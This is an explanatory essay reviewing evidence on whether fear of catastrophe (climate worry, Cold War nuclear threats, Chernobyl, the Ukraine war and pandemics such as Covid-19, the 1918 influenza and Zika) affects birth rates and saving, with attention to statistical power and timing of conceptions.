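A study may find no significant link because none exists or because it included too few births to detect one. A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. Because chance can make an estimate smaller than the true effect, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

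The table applies this rule to the main results. The standard error for the German first-birth rate is a rough estimate from the number of births, assuming that a third of people were very concerned. The true standard error would be somewhat larger because of the adjustments. The German figure for parenthood by 40 assumes that 72 per cent of people became parents, as in the sample that Peters and colleagues followed for 20 years.

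| Study | Comparison | Estimated difference | Difference it would detect four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova and Balbo | One point more pessimistic | 16% lower odds per year | 18% lower odds |
| Peters and colleagues | Very concerned and others, yearly | 7% lower rate | 14% lower rate |
| Peters and colleagues | Very concerned and others, parent by 40 | Not significant | 9 percentage points |
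| Powdthavee and colleagues | Greener habits (one standard deviation) | 2.8 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |
| Powdthavee and colleagues | Climate beliefs (one standard deviation) | 0.9 percentage points | 2.5 percentage points |

The German study found no significant link, but its data are compatible with anything from a first-birth rate about 16 per cent lower among the very concerned to one about 4 per cent higher. If worry had raised the share of people who had no children by 40 from 28 to 33 per cent, the study would more likely than not have missed it.

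Low power also makes the significant results less reliable. If the true effect of a point of pessimism in the Netherlands were half as large as Ivanova and Balbo estimated, only about one in four studies as large as theirs would get a significant result. Those that did would overstate the effect by at least half, because a smaller estimate would not have been significant. Journals and newspapers favor significant results, so the published estimates are probably too high on average. The ten-year gap of 6 percentage points is better treated as an upper estimate than as the most likely value.

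An effect too small for these studies to detect could still matter to a country. If a third of childless adults are very worried and their first-birth rate is 14 per cent lower as a result, first births fall by nearly 5 per cent. A panel the size of the German one would miss that 14 per cent difference one time in five. To detect a 5 per cent difference between the very worried and everyone else, researchers would need about 13,000 first births, nine times as many as Peters and colleagues had.

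## Births under the threat of nuclear war

The Dutch, German and British panels included too few first births to reveal a small effect. National records cover every birth, and the Cold War was the longest period in which large shares of the public in rich countries told pollsters they expected a catastrophe. But birth records don't show what parents believed, so researchers must infer the effect of fear from when and where births rose or fell.

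### The baby boom

American women had 76 million babies in the 18 peak years of the baby boom, 30 million more than in the previous 18 years, according to *Understanding the Baby Boom* (Works in Progress, 2023). Those were also the first years of nuclear weapons. *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of American attitudes to the bomb, describes more than a decade of deep nuclear fear before 1963, during which schools held air-raid drills and the government showed films on how to survive an attack.

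During these years Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether they expected another world war within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) collects the answers. The table shows some of them beside the total fertility rate for the following year, from official birth statistics.

| Gallup poll | Expected a world war within five years | Total fertility rate a year later |
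|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | 3.4 |
| December 1952 | 54% | 3.4 |
| December 1954 | 50% | 3.6 |
| November 1957 | 34% | 3.7 |
| August 1959 | 19% | 3.7 |
| September 1961 | 53% | 3.5 |
| April 1963 | 24% | 3.2 |
| June 1965 | 34% | 2.7 |

In March 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, three quarters of Americans expected a world war. A year later, the US total fertility rate was about twice what it is today. Believing that a catastrophe is coming is not enough to produce low birth rates.

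The share of people expecting war and the fertility rate don't move together in any consistent way. From 1951 to 1959 the share expecting war fell by three quarters while the fertility rate rose, as one would expect if fear had been holding births back. But from 1961 to 1963 the share fell by half, and the fertility rate fell too. The contraceptive pill had gone on sale in 1960, and family size was shrinking for reasons that had little to do with the Soviet threat.

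Fear could still have lowered births during the baby boom, because other strong causes were raising them. The boom began in the mid-1930s, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, and it reached neutral Ireland and Switzerland. An analysis described in Works in Progress compared American states and attributed 1.08 extra children per woman, or 58 per cent of the rise, to medical advances that made childbirth safer. That implies a total rise of almost 1.9 children per woman. If fear of war had lowered births by 0.1 per woman, the rise without it would have been about 2.0, and nobody could detect that difference from national totals. A reduction of 0.1 would be easier to notice today, when it would be 6 per cent of the American rate.

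People can also be pessimistic about the world but optimistic about their own prospects. The economist Richard Easterlin proposed in 1961 that people who grew up in the Great Depression had large families during the baby boom because they were better off than they had expected to be. Works in Progress considers the evidence for this theory weak, and notes that even favourable studies attribute only a small part of the boom to it, such as 12 per cent. If the theory is partly right, though, births in the 1950s depended much more on how a young couple's wage and house compared with their parents' than on the Soviet threat.

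Gallup's question was also about a world war, which many Americans expected to live through even though most assumed that the next major war would be nuclear. When Gallup asked in January 1951 how safe people would feel in their own community in an atomic war, 42 per cent said safe and 50 per cent unsafe. Someone who expected a war on the scale of the last one, which most American families had survived, had much less reason to decide against having children than someone who expected everyone to die.

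### October 1962

A sudden scare is easier to study than a decade of fear, because researchers can look for a change in births about nine months later. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for six days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World* (Raschky and Wang, 2012) tests whether the crisis affected American births. A revised version, published in *Applied Economics* in 2017, uses data from IPUMS, an archive of American census and survey records.

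The whole country heard the same broadcast, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Raschky and Wang instead assumed that the risk of dying varied by state, and measured it by a state's distance from Cuba and its number of military installations, which were likely targets. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in births in more exposed states with the change in less exposed ones over the same period. This cancels out anything that affected every state equally, such as a national recession.

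The military historian Christopher Lawrence reproduces the main findings in a blog post (*We Will Bury You, Part Dva*). On average, the Cuban Missile Crisis had no effect on births, but births surged eight to ten months later in states closer to Cuba and in states with more military installations.

Births rose in states near Cuba according to the 2012 abstract, and fell in states far from it according to the 2017 abstract. Both descriptions can come from the same comparison. In an invented example, a group of near states and a group of far states would each have had 10,000 births in the summer of 1963 without the crisis.

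| | Without the crisis | If births rose near Cuba | If births fell far from Cuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near states | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,000 |
| Far states | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| Gap | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Difference-in-differences estimates the gap, which is 300 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how many births there would have been without a crisis, which they can only guess from earlier years. American birth rates were falling in the early 1960s. A forecast of births that was 3 per cent too low or too high would make an ordinary summer in the far states look like a rise or a fall.

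The finding of no average effect may reconcile the abstracts. If the national total didn't change, births must have risen in the near states and fallen in the far ones, perhaps by 150 each, and each abstract reports only one of these changes. But a finding of "no effect" usually means that any effect was too small to distinguish from chance, so births could have risen in one group alone.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the surge to fear. A baby conceived during the public part of the crisis was due in the second half of July 1963, but births eight to ten months after the crisis come from conceptions between about the start of October and early December 1962, a period of nine or ten weeks. If conceptions had risen by half in the week of the crisis and stayed normal otherwise, births from the whole period would have risen by only about 5 per cent. About half of the period also falls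 after 28 October, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw the missiles, so some of the surge might have come from couples who were celebrating. Relief was presumably greatest where the danger had seemed greatest, so it would produce the same regional pattern as fear.

States near Cuba are also in the South, where summers are hotter, incomes were lower in 1962, and births follow a different seasonal pattern. Military bases are a difficult measure too, because the armed forces were moving men around the country that month. Couples who spend a last night together before a deployment can raise births near bases even if neither partner thinks about whether the base is a target.

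### Likely death and a likely aftermath

To explain their results, Raschky and Wang suggested in 2012 that people who may die soon care very little about the future and so have more sex with less caution. In the 2017 version, they added that people more likely to survive the catastrophe and live with its consequences have fewer children.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a couple who don't want a baby yet value a night together without contraception at 2 points and count the risk of pregnancy as a loss of 3. In normal times they abstain. If they believe there is a 50 per cent chance that they will be dead within a week, the expected loss falls to 1.5, because a pregnancy would affect them only if they lived, and they go ahead. A similar couple far from any target believe there is a 50 per cent chance that they will survive in a ruined country, where the loss would be 9 points, and a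 50 per cent chance that life will go on as normal. Their expected loss is half of 9 plus half of 3, or 6, so they are more careful than usual.

This theory concerns behaviour over a few days, mostly among people who weren't planning a child, so it doesn't imply that anyone in Florida wanted a larger family. Some of the experiments on mortality salience found that people wished for a child who would outlive them. That wish could produce the same result only among couples who expected the child to survive a nuclear attack.

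The theory holds only if people near Cuba expected to die and people far away expected to survive. Polls offer limited support for this. Several months after the crisis, Gallup asked Americans about their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war. Fifty-two per cent said "poor", 37 per cent said "just 50-50", and only 5 per cent said "very good". Few people were therefore confident of surviving, even in the states farthest from Cuba. Gallup's 1951 poll suggests that location affected people's sense of safety only moderately, since 56 per cent felt unsafe in cities and towns of more than 10,000 people, compared with 44 per cent in smaller places.

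Most people also carried on much as usual during the crisis, according to interviews that Smith analyses. The National Opinion Research Center surveyed two Illinois communities in the spring of 1962 and interviewed 547 of the same people again between 27 October and 4 November. Sixty-five per cent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week, up from 27 per cent in the spring. But only 11.5 per cent had done anything differently because of Cuba, and 4 per cent had done anything for their safety. The share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 per cent, and only 2 per cent of the worries people listed were about surviving a war.

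Drinking did rise noticeably. This may have led to a few unplanned conceptions, though it is hard to see why there would have been more of them in states near Cuba. The interviews were all done in Illinois, well inland, and people in Miami may have been far more frightened. Still, if Illinois was typical, most people kept their usual habits through a week of extreme danger, which fits the finding of no average effect better than it fits either half of the theory.

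Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis. An economics index lists four works that cite Raschky and Wang: two on stock markets during the Cuban missile crisis, one on contraception in Mali, and one on wartime bombing and births in Japan. One short article, with two measures of exposure and around fifty states, is weak evidence for a general rule about how people respond to the threat of catastrophe.

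### What teenagers said in the 1980s

Nuclear fear rose again around 1980, and this time researchers asked young people about it directly. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviews the surveys. The best of them covered more than 16,000 American high school seniors each year. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 per cent in 1976 to 31 per cent in 1982. Over the same years, the share who agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be "the fate of all mankind within my lifetime" rose from 23 to 35 per cent among boys and from 20 to 36 per cent among girls.

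Fear was at least as common elsewhere. Four out of five Finns aged 12 to 18 named war among their three main fears, and about half of West Germans aged 18 to 24 expected nuclear war to destroy the world. In *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 New Jersey students, a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast. These are among the highest recorded levels of belief in a coming global catastrophe, and the people who held it were nearing the age when most couples start a family.

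Very few of the surveys asked about children. Researchers interviewed 31 teenagers in the Boston area, and a few had decided not to have any because of the nuclear threat. In a 1984 Gallup poll of 514 teenagers, 49 per cent said the possibility of nuclear war had some influence on their plans for the future, and 25 per cent called the influence serious. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported on a 1980 Harvard study in which half of the pupils said the threat affected their plans for marriage and careers. This was probably the survey that Beardslee ran with the psychiatrist John Mack. Its main weakness, according to Beardslee, was that the questionnaire covered only nuclear issues, so pupils knew what the researchers were interested in.

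Californian students rated nuclear war third among 20 worries, after the death of a parent and bad grades, even though researchers had hidden the question among others. However, the most worried students were better adjusted than their classmates and more hopeful that people could prevent a war. In Toronto, the more anxious students thought more about their own futures. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* helps explain this. Concern about nuclear war had hardly any correlation with despair about it, and concerned students tended to be interested in government and to feel that they could influence it. Pollsters who ask how often people worry may therefore be counting politically active people, who have no particular reason to avoid parenthood.

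Beardslee concluded in 1986 that there was little evidence on whether these attitudes affected what young people did. Records of the children that generation went on to have now allow a rough test. Students who left high school in 1986 were born around 1968, and those who left in 1996 were born around 1978. According to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, 69 per cent of the first group worried often or sometimes about nuclear war, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Yet in Kearney, Levine and Pardue's comparison, the generations of women to which both groups belong had similar numbers of children by each age. The fall in nuclear worry had no visible effect on how many children women had, or when.

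If fear in youth permanently lowers births, as Sussman's argument about the present generation suggests, women who grew up under Reagan and Brezhnev should have had fewer children than those who grew up under Clinton. They did not, though other changes may have hidden an effect. The fear had also faded by the time most of the older group were deciding whether to have children, since the Soviet Union collapsed when they were about 23. The comparison is therefore evidence against a lasting effect of teenage fear, but not against an effect of fear that people still feel at 30.

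National figures from the period support the same conclusion. The American total fertility rate rose from 1.83 in 1980 to 2.07 in 1990, and the rise began while nuclear fear was at or near its height.

### Chernobyl

Fear of radiation has a clearer link to births than fear of the bomb. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and wind carried fallout across much of Europe. *Reduction in live births in Japan*, a study of births after the 2011 Fukushima accident, reports that births fell in Greece, Italy, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Hungary in the first three months of 1987. Most researchers attributed the fall to anxiety, and a Finnish team considered it "probably not a biological effect of radiation".

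Anxiety can reduce births by leading couples to avoid conceiving or by ending pregnancies through abortion or miscarriage, and the timing of the missing births helps to separate the two. A woman who conceived just before the explosion was due around 17 January 1987, so births missing before that date must result from abortions or miscarriages. Most births missing in February and March result from couples avoiding conception in May and June 1986, although some women could have conceived in those months and then had an abortion.

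The best-known estimate of abortions comes from Greece, where Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues calculated in 1987 that women had ended about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies, or 23 per cent of early pregnancies at the time of the accident. Many obstetricians at first thought abortion was prudent or could not resist frightened patients' requests, although the doses in Greece were far too low to justify it. The researchers inferred the figure from a shortfall in births rather than counting abortions, so it would also include any miscarriages.

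A much larger estimate also circulated, that women across Western Europe had ended 100,000 to 200,000 wanted pregnancies. It is hard to believe, because about a million women there were in the first three months of pregnancy at any time, so between a tenth and a fifth of them would have had to have an abortion out of fear. Researchers in countries with good abortion registers later found nothing like this. In Sweden, which received some of the heaviest fallout outside the Soviet Union, legal abortions did not noticeably increase. In Norway, conceptions fell but induced abortions did not rise. In both countries the fall in births seems to have come mainly from couples who waited to conceive.

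Later reviews also suggest that much of the fear was misplaced. In 2000 the United Nations committee on radiation found no increase in birth defects or stillbirths that it could link to radiation from the accident. *Population monitoring of trisomy 21* disputes this for Down syndrome, citing increases in West Berlin, Scotland and Sweden. Around Chernobyl, where doses were much higher, *Reproductive Effects of Exposure to Low-Dose Ionizing Radiation* describes falling birth rates alongside high rates of anxiety and depression, more deaths around the time of birth, and severe economic losses. It is impossible to say how much of the fall in births there came from fear.

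The same difficulty arises with Fukushima. Births in Fukushima City were on average 10 per cent lower over the two years after the accident, and births in Iwaki, about 30 miles south of the reactors, were 20 per cent lower in 2012 than in 2011. But an earthquake and a tsunami had also struck the region, and families with young children had good reason to leave.

Western Europe after Chernobyl is therefore the clearer case. Unlike fear of war, the fear there concerned the health of a particular baby, and people could respond by waiting to conceive until the fallout had decayed. Many of the missing births probably came later, although the figures for early 1987 can't confirm this.

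### Europe after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 revived the fear of nuclear war. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, note that Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons, and that in August 2022 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of a nuclear danger not seen since the height of the Cold War. In a more recent YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans thought their country was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years.

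Births in the European Union fell from about 4.1 million in 2021 to 3.9 million in 2022 and 3.7 million in 2023. Most of the 2022 drop came too early to be a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A child conceived on the day of the invasion was due in mid-November, so only births in about the last six weeks of 2022 could reflect any reaction to it.

The timing of the 2023 drop in births fits an effect of nuclear fear, but the war also brought an energy crisis. Gas prices soared, and inflation in the euro area passed 10 per cent in October 2022. Couples worried about heating a larger flat would have postponed a child in the same months as couples worried about a nuclear strike. Comparing countries doesn't easily separate the two effects, because several of the countries nearest the fighting also relied heavily on Russian gas. They also took in large numbers of refugees, whose babies added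 to the number of births.

The timing of conceptions could help separate the effect of nuclear fear from that of rising prices. Energy bills and other prices rose over many months, whereas alarm about nuclear weapons came in bursts, such as those after Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert in late February 2022 and after his threats that September. If nuclear fear affected births, conceptions should have dipped in those weeks and then partly recovered, and the dips should have been similar in countries with high and low energy costs. A steady decline that was deepest where bills rose most would point to rising costs. Without such a comparison, the fall in European births after 2022 is weak evidence that nuclear fear affected births.

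Research on public reactions to nuclear weapons offers little evidence on whether the threat affects births. Kause and colleagues searched for studies since the end of the Cold War and found 256 suitable articles, which they describe as mostly scattered, one-off work. They sort people's responses into beliefs, feelings, knowledge and actions, but their examples of actions are political, such as writing to an elected representative or giving money to a campaign. Delaying a child is harder to observe than these actions, and it is more easily attributed to other causes.

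### Saving less for the future

Economists have also looked for an effect of nuclear fear on saving, which, like having children, makes sense only if people expect a future. Suppose someone believes that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill them or wipe out their savings. Money they put away for 20 years then has only a 67 per cent chance of being of any use to them, which gives them more reason to spend it now, much as if the bank had cut its interest rate by two percentage points.

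The economist Joel Slemrod tested whether the threat of nuclear war reduced American saving after the Second World War. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), he measured the threat with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Private saving was lower when the threat was greater. The effect was large and statistically significant, but Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) repeated the analysis with several other measures of the threat.

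The Doomsday Clock is a poor measure of what ordinary savers believed. It stood at two minutes to midnight, its most alarming setting of the Cold War, from 1953 to 1960. Over almost the same years, the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected a world war within five years fell from 56 to 19 per cent. The clock did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Because it changed only nine times between 1947 and 1980, anything else that rose and fell slowly over those decades, such as taxes or the age of the population, could produce the same correlation.

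A later study, Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1992), avoided this problem by using telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and planned to save less, even after adjustment for demographic, economic and psychological differences. But like most studies of climate worry and family plans, the surveys compared fearful people with others at one time. People with no money to spare may well be more pessimistic in general, which could explain the link.

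The theory also fits the following years poorly. The Cold War ended, the Doomsday Clock moved back to 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, and by 1996 nuclear worry among high school students had fallen to less than a third of its 1984 level. If the theory were right, Americans would have saved more, but their saving rate kept falling through the 1990s. Rising share prices and easier credit may have outweighed the effect of peace, much as safer childbirth and cheaper housing may have outweighed the effect of fear on births in the 1950s.

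Even if fear reduces saving, it may not reduce births. Savers get nothing back until later, whereas parents start to enjoy a child's company within weeks. A couple who expect the world to end in ten years have almost no reason to pay into a pension, but they could still want to spend those years with a child.

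## Births during pandemics

Any effect of Cold War fears on births must have come from what people expected, because the nuclear war they feared never happened. In a pandemic, people experience the harm while they fear it. They fall ill, lose wages or lose a partner, clinics close, and lockdowns keep couples who live apart from meeting. In *Human fertility after a disaster*, Lee, Batyra and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of births after epidemics, earthquakes and other disasters, and sorted the explanations that researchers had proposed into 13 groups. Psychological effects are only one of these groups, and others include economic uncertainty, migration, miscarriage and deaths among people of childbearing age.

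As after Chernobyl, the timing of the fall in births helps to separate some of these explanations. If couples decide to wait, births start to fall only about nine months later.

### What people planned and forecasters expected

Lindberg, Mueller and colleagues at the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, surveyed 2,009 American women aged 18 to 49 between 30 April and 6 May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Over 40% of US women are changing pregnancy plans because of pandemic*, 34 per cent wanted to get pregnant later or have fewer children because of the pandemic, and about 17 per cent wanted to get pregnant sooner or have more. The share who wanted to wait or have fewer was 48 per cent among Hispanic women, 44 per cent among Black women and 28 per cent among white women. In surveys in other countries, between 30 and 80 per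 cent of people who had planned a pregnancy within a year had postponed or dropped the plan, according to *Factors Associated With Changes in Pregnancy Intention Among Women*.

In June 2020, Kearney and Levine's Brookings report *Half a million fewer children?* forecast a large fall in American births. They expected unemployment to be 7 to 10 percentage points higher that year, and in earlier downturns each extra point had been associated with about 1 per cent fewer births. With 3.8 million births a year, that implied 266,000 to 380,000 fewer. They added a further reduction for anxiety and social distancing, based on the 1918 influenza pandemic, and predicted that many of the lost births would not be made up later.

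| United States | Figure |
|---|---|
| Women's plans, spring 2020 | 34% wanted children later or fewer; about 17% moved the other way |
| Kearney and Levine's forecast for 2021 | 300,000 to 500,000 fewer births (8 to 13%) |
| Forecast by the economist Joshua Wilde and colleagues | 15% fewer births by 2021 |
| Births recorded, August 2020 to February 2021 | 97,000 fewer than expected (about 4%) |
| Births recorded, March to September 2021 | 31,000 more than expected |

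The recorded figures come from *The US COVID-19 Baby Bust and Rebound* (Kearney and Levine, 2022), which compared births with earlier trends and the usual seasonal pattern. About 56,000 of the 97,000 missing births would have been conceived before March 2020, so they were not the result of couples deciding to wait. Kearney and Levine attribute about 20,000 of these to a drop in immigration by pregnant women, and the rest to miscarriages, abortions or errors in estimating when conception took place. The other 41,000 result from fewer conceptions in March, April and May 2020. About 950,000 births occur in an ordinary three months, so conceptions fell by about 4 per cent in the frightening early months of the pandemic, partly because of lost jobs.

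In *The COVID-19 baby bump in the United States*, Bailey, Currie and Schwandt (2023) found an even weaker response among women born in the country. Mothers born abroad had 22 per cent of American births in 2019 but accounted for 60 per cent of the decline in 2020, and births to them began to fall in January, before the lockdowns. Births to women born in the United States were 31,000 (1 per cent) below trend in 2020 and 71,000 above it in 2021. Total births in 2021 were about 32,000 above the pre-pandemic trend, whereas Kearney and Levine had forecast a loss of hundreds of thousands for that year.

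Fear may still explain part of the early dip. Births fell more in states with more Covid-19 cases, even after Kearney and Levine accounted for unemployment and household spending, but case numbers reflect illness as well as fear. The later recovery was weaker in states that required masks, and Kearney and Levine suggest this may reflect greater anxiety. Mask rules were more common in states run by Democrats, though, so political differences could also explain the pattern.

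### The rise in 2021 and the fall in 2022

Other rich countries followed a similar pattern. *Pandemic roller-coaster?* (Sobotka, Zeman and colleagues, 2024) tracked monthly births in 38 countries and found the sharpest drop in January 2021, nine months after the first wave. Births recovered in March, so conceptions had recovered by about June 2020, before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work. *Comparing the Millennium and Pandemic Fertility Upticks* (Burkimsher, 2026) found that the total fertility rate rose in 31 of 39 countries in 2021, by 0.04 on average, and then fell almost everywhere in 2022.

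The table gives total fertility rates for six countries, taken from *Birth rate decline in the later phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Winkler-Dworak, Zeman and Sobotka, 2024).

| Country | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.32 |
| Germany | 1.54 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Sweden | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Spain | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| United States | 1.70 | 1.64 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
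| South Korea | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In most countries, the increase in 2021 came from people who were already parents. Burkimsher found that second and later births, particularly to older mothers, raised the rates while first births stayed low, and that in 13 countries where the overall rate rose, the rate for women under 30 fell. In *Swedish Fertility Developments Before, During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025), Ohlsson-Wijk and Andersson used population registers to show that the extra second births in 2021 were mostly to mothers whose first child was between 18 months and three years old. In 2022, births fell among mothers whose first child was slightly older. In other words, many couples had a planned second child after two years instead of three. The change was strongest among women with higher education and incomes, who were probably best able to benefit from working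 at home.

In the United States, by contrast, Bailey and colleagues found the largest increases in first births and among women under 25. Their results probably differ from Burkimsher's partly because they compared births with a falling trend, while Burkimsher compared 2021 with 2020. First births that stopped falling would count as an increase by the first method but not the second.

Fear of the virus does not easily explain the fall in births in 2022. Across the 26 countries that Winkler-Dworak and colleagues studied, the total fertility rate dropped by 6 per cent between November 2021 and April 2022. Couples would have conceived those babies from about February to July 2021, as vaccines became available and governments began to lift restrictions. If the danger had been holding births down, births should have risen.

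Winkler-Dworak and colleagues link the fall to inflation, the end of restrictions and the vaccination campaign. A typical rise of five percentage points in consumer prices went with about three fewer births per 100 women in the monthly total fertility rate. Births also fell nine months after first doses spread and recovered by nearly as much once people had completed the course. This suggests that some women, out of concern for the baby, postponed pregnancy for a few months until they were fully protected.

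They also found that strict lockdowns were associated with fewer births in countries with little trust in government, followed by a partial recovery a month later. In countries with more trust, stricter rules were associated with more births. Comolli's Swiss study had also linked falling trust to uncertainty about having children. But prices, vaccination and reopening all changed within the same few months in most of the 26 countries, so regressions can't separate their effects very reliably.

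### What the forecasts and surveys missed

Kearney and Levine's forecast failed mainly because the recession was short. American unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April 2020 but had fallen to 6.9 per cent by October, and government payments raised some low-paid workers' incomes above their previous wages. That December, Kearney and Levine reduced the drop in births they were forecasting, but they were still too pessimistic. They had based their forecast on unemployment, not on what women said in surveys, so their error does not by itself discredit the surveys.

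The surveys were nevertheless a poor guide to the number of births. Conceptions fell by about 4 per cent. Naively subtracting the 17 per cent of women who wanted children sooner or wanted more from the 34 per cent who wanted to wait or have fewer would have given a fall of about 17 per cent. One reason the fall was smaller is that only about 6 per cent of American women of childbearing age have a baby in any given year, so most of the women who told Guttmacher that they wanted a child later would not have had one in 2021 anyway.

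Even a short delay is enough to produce both the dip and the recovery in births. A couple who put off trying to conceive from April to July 2020 would have had a baby in April 2021 instead of January. *Baby Bump or Baby Slump?*, a study of births in Australia, notes that surveys during the pandemic mostly found people putting their plans on hold. Yet Burkimsher found that Australia's total fertility rate rose in 2021.

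The Guttmacher Institute's *New Study Finds That 15% Of People Want Fewer Children* reports that the share of people who wanted to have children later or have fewer fell from 34 per cent to 15 per cent in a second survey, in the summer of 2021. Their three main reasons were money, fear of being pregnant or giving birth in a pandemic, and the feeling that it "didn't seem like a good time to bring kids into the world". The last reason is close to what people tell pollsters about climate change and war. Births were above the pre-pandemic trend even while some Americans were giving that reason.

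The surveys were more useful for predicting which groups would wait. In the Guttmacher survey, lower-income women were somewhat more likely than others to say they wanted to delay having children or have fewer. Stone, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) found in *Fertility trends and selective fertility in Wales during the COVID-19 pandemic* that, from December 2020 to April 2021, Welsh birth rates were about 7 per cent lower than expected. The dip lasted until August in the poorest areas but was not significant in the least deprived. *Parental socioeconomic composition of birth cohorts changed during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the share of babies born to better-off parents rose in seven countries, including England, Spain and the United States.

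Young women's plans also changed more than other women's. *Comparison of Pregnancy Preferences Preceding vs Year 1 of the COVID-19 Pandemic* followed women in the American Southwest and found that after cases surged in the summer of 2020, those aged 15 to 24 became keener to avoid pregnancy, while the preferences of those aged 25 to 34 hardly changed. The birth rate among Welsh teenagers fell by about a sixth and had not recovered by April 2023. *Age-specific impact of COVID-19 on birth rates in Japan* reports that births to women aged 20 to 24 fell further and further below predictions. Fear is only one possible reason, because teenagers under lockdown also had fewer chances to meet, which would reduce unplanned pregnancies.

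### Stress and disagreement within couples

Most births need two people to agree, but surveys of individuals usually record only one partner's views. *Different-sex American couples' stress, uncertainty, and fertility desires during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Guzzo, VanBergen and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of both partners in 608 couples between September 2020 and April 2021. Each partner reported whether they wanted a child, or another child, and rated their stress about money and about coronavirus infection in the family on a scale from 1 to 5. Separate questions measured strain in the relationship.

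In 54 per cent of couples, neither partner wanted a child, and in 22 per cent both did. In almost all of the remaining 24 per cent the partners disagreed, though in a few both were unsure. The ratio of disagreeing or unsure couples to couples in which both partners wanted a child was twice as high for each extra point in the couple's average stress about money, 1.8 times as high for each extra point of worry about infection, and 2.8 times as high for each extra point of relationship strain.

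People's own stress did not predict whether they wanted a child. Guzzo and colleagues conclude that stress affects couples rather than individuals, perhaps because partners react to it differently. This would help explain why frightened people may still say they want children but not have them soon. The survey took place at one time, however, so disagreement about having a baby may have caused some of the couples' stress.

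The results for partners' stress are less convincing. Men whose partners felt more relationship strain than they did were less keen to have a child. So were women whose partners worried less about infection than they did. Guzzo and colleagues had expected the opposite for these women, and suggest that they might doubt their partners would take a child's health seriously. But the study made twelve comparisons of this kind, so there would be a nearly 50% chance of at least one significant result even if partners' stress made no difference.

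### The influenza pandemics of 1889–90 and 1918–20

The earliest known scientific observation of births after a disaster dates from 1892 and concerns the influenza pandemic of 1889–90. Lee and colleagues report that births fell nine to ten months after deaths peaked, then rose above normal before settling. The pandemic of 1918–20 was far deadlier and, unusually, killed many people aged 20 to 40. In the 21 American states with usable records, each wave of deaths lowered the birth rate nine months later from about 24 to 21 per 1,000 people, a fall of 12.5 per cent.

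Illness alone, without any fear, could have produced this fall in births 40 weeks after the deaths. If one partner was ill in a quarter of couples during the worst month, and half of those couples missed their chance to conceive as a result, conceptions would fall by 12.5 per cent. Chandra, Sarkar and Rynjah (2024), in *Birth Patterns in the Aftermath of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in India*, found the same 40-week gap in Madras, where few couples could have had effective contraception. Deliberate postponement is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause there, though Chandra and colleagues regard the mechanism as an open question.

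Lost pregnancies explain less of the fall in births. Influenza raised the risk of losing a baby, but losses in the middle or later months of pregnancy would have reduced births within about six months of the pandemic's peak. *Stillbirth Risk during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Arizona, USA* cites a decline in Arizona nine to eleven months after the peak, so most of the missing babies were either never conceived or lost within weeks of conception.

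Researchers disagree more about what happened to births after the 1918 pandemic. *Potential Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Future Birth Rate* describes a baby boom in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 1920, and attributes it to couples who hurried to marry and have children after surviving the epidemic. In Britain, the return of soldiers from the First World War could also explain the boom. Norway and Sweden were neutral, so few of their men had been away fighting, but the end of the war also ended shortages and uncertainty there. Births also rose above normal after the 1889–90 pandemic, which did not coincide with the end of a major war.

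Births can rise after an outbreak without any change of mood, because women who did not conceive during it are neither pregnant nor breastfeeding a few months later, so more women than usual are able to conceive. In the American states, births returned to normal after each wave but did not rise above normal. Kearney and Levine took this to mean that the missing births were lost for good, but couples could have made them up over the following ten years without a noticeable rise in any one month.

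### Zika and fear for the baby

Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes, is the clearest case of a health scare that lowered births. It usually makes adults only mildly ill, and Brazil did not lock down in response to the 2015–16 epidemic. But infection in pregnancy can damage a baby's brain, and in late 2015 the authorities linked the virus to a surge in babies born with unusually small heads. *Fertility trends during successive novel infectious disease outbreaks* reports that births fell abruptly about nine months after the link became public.

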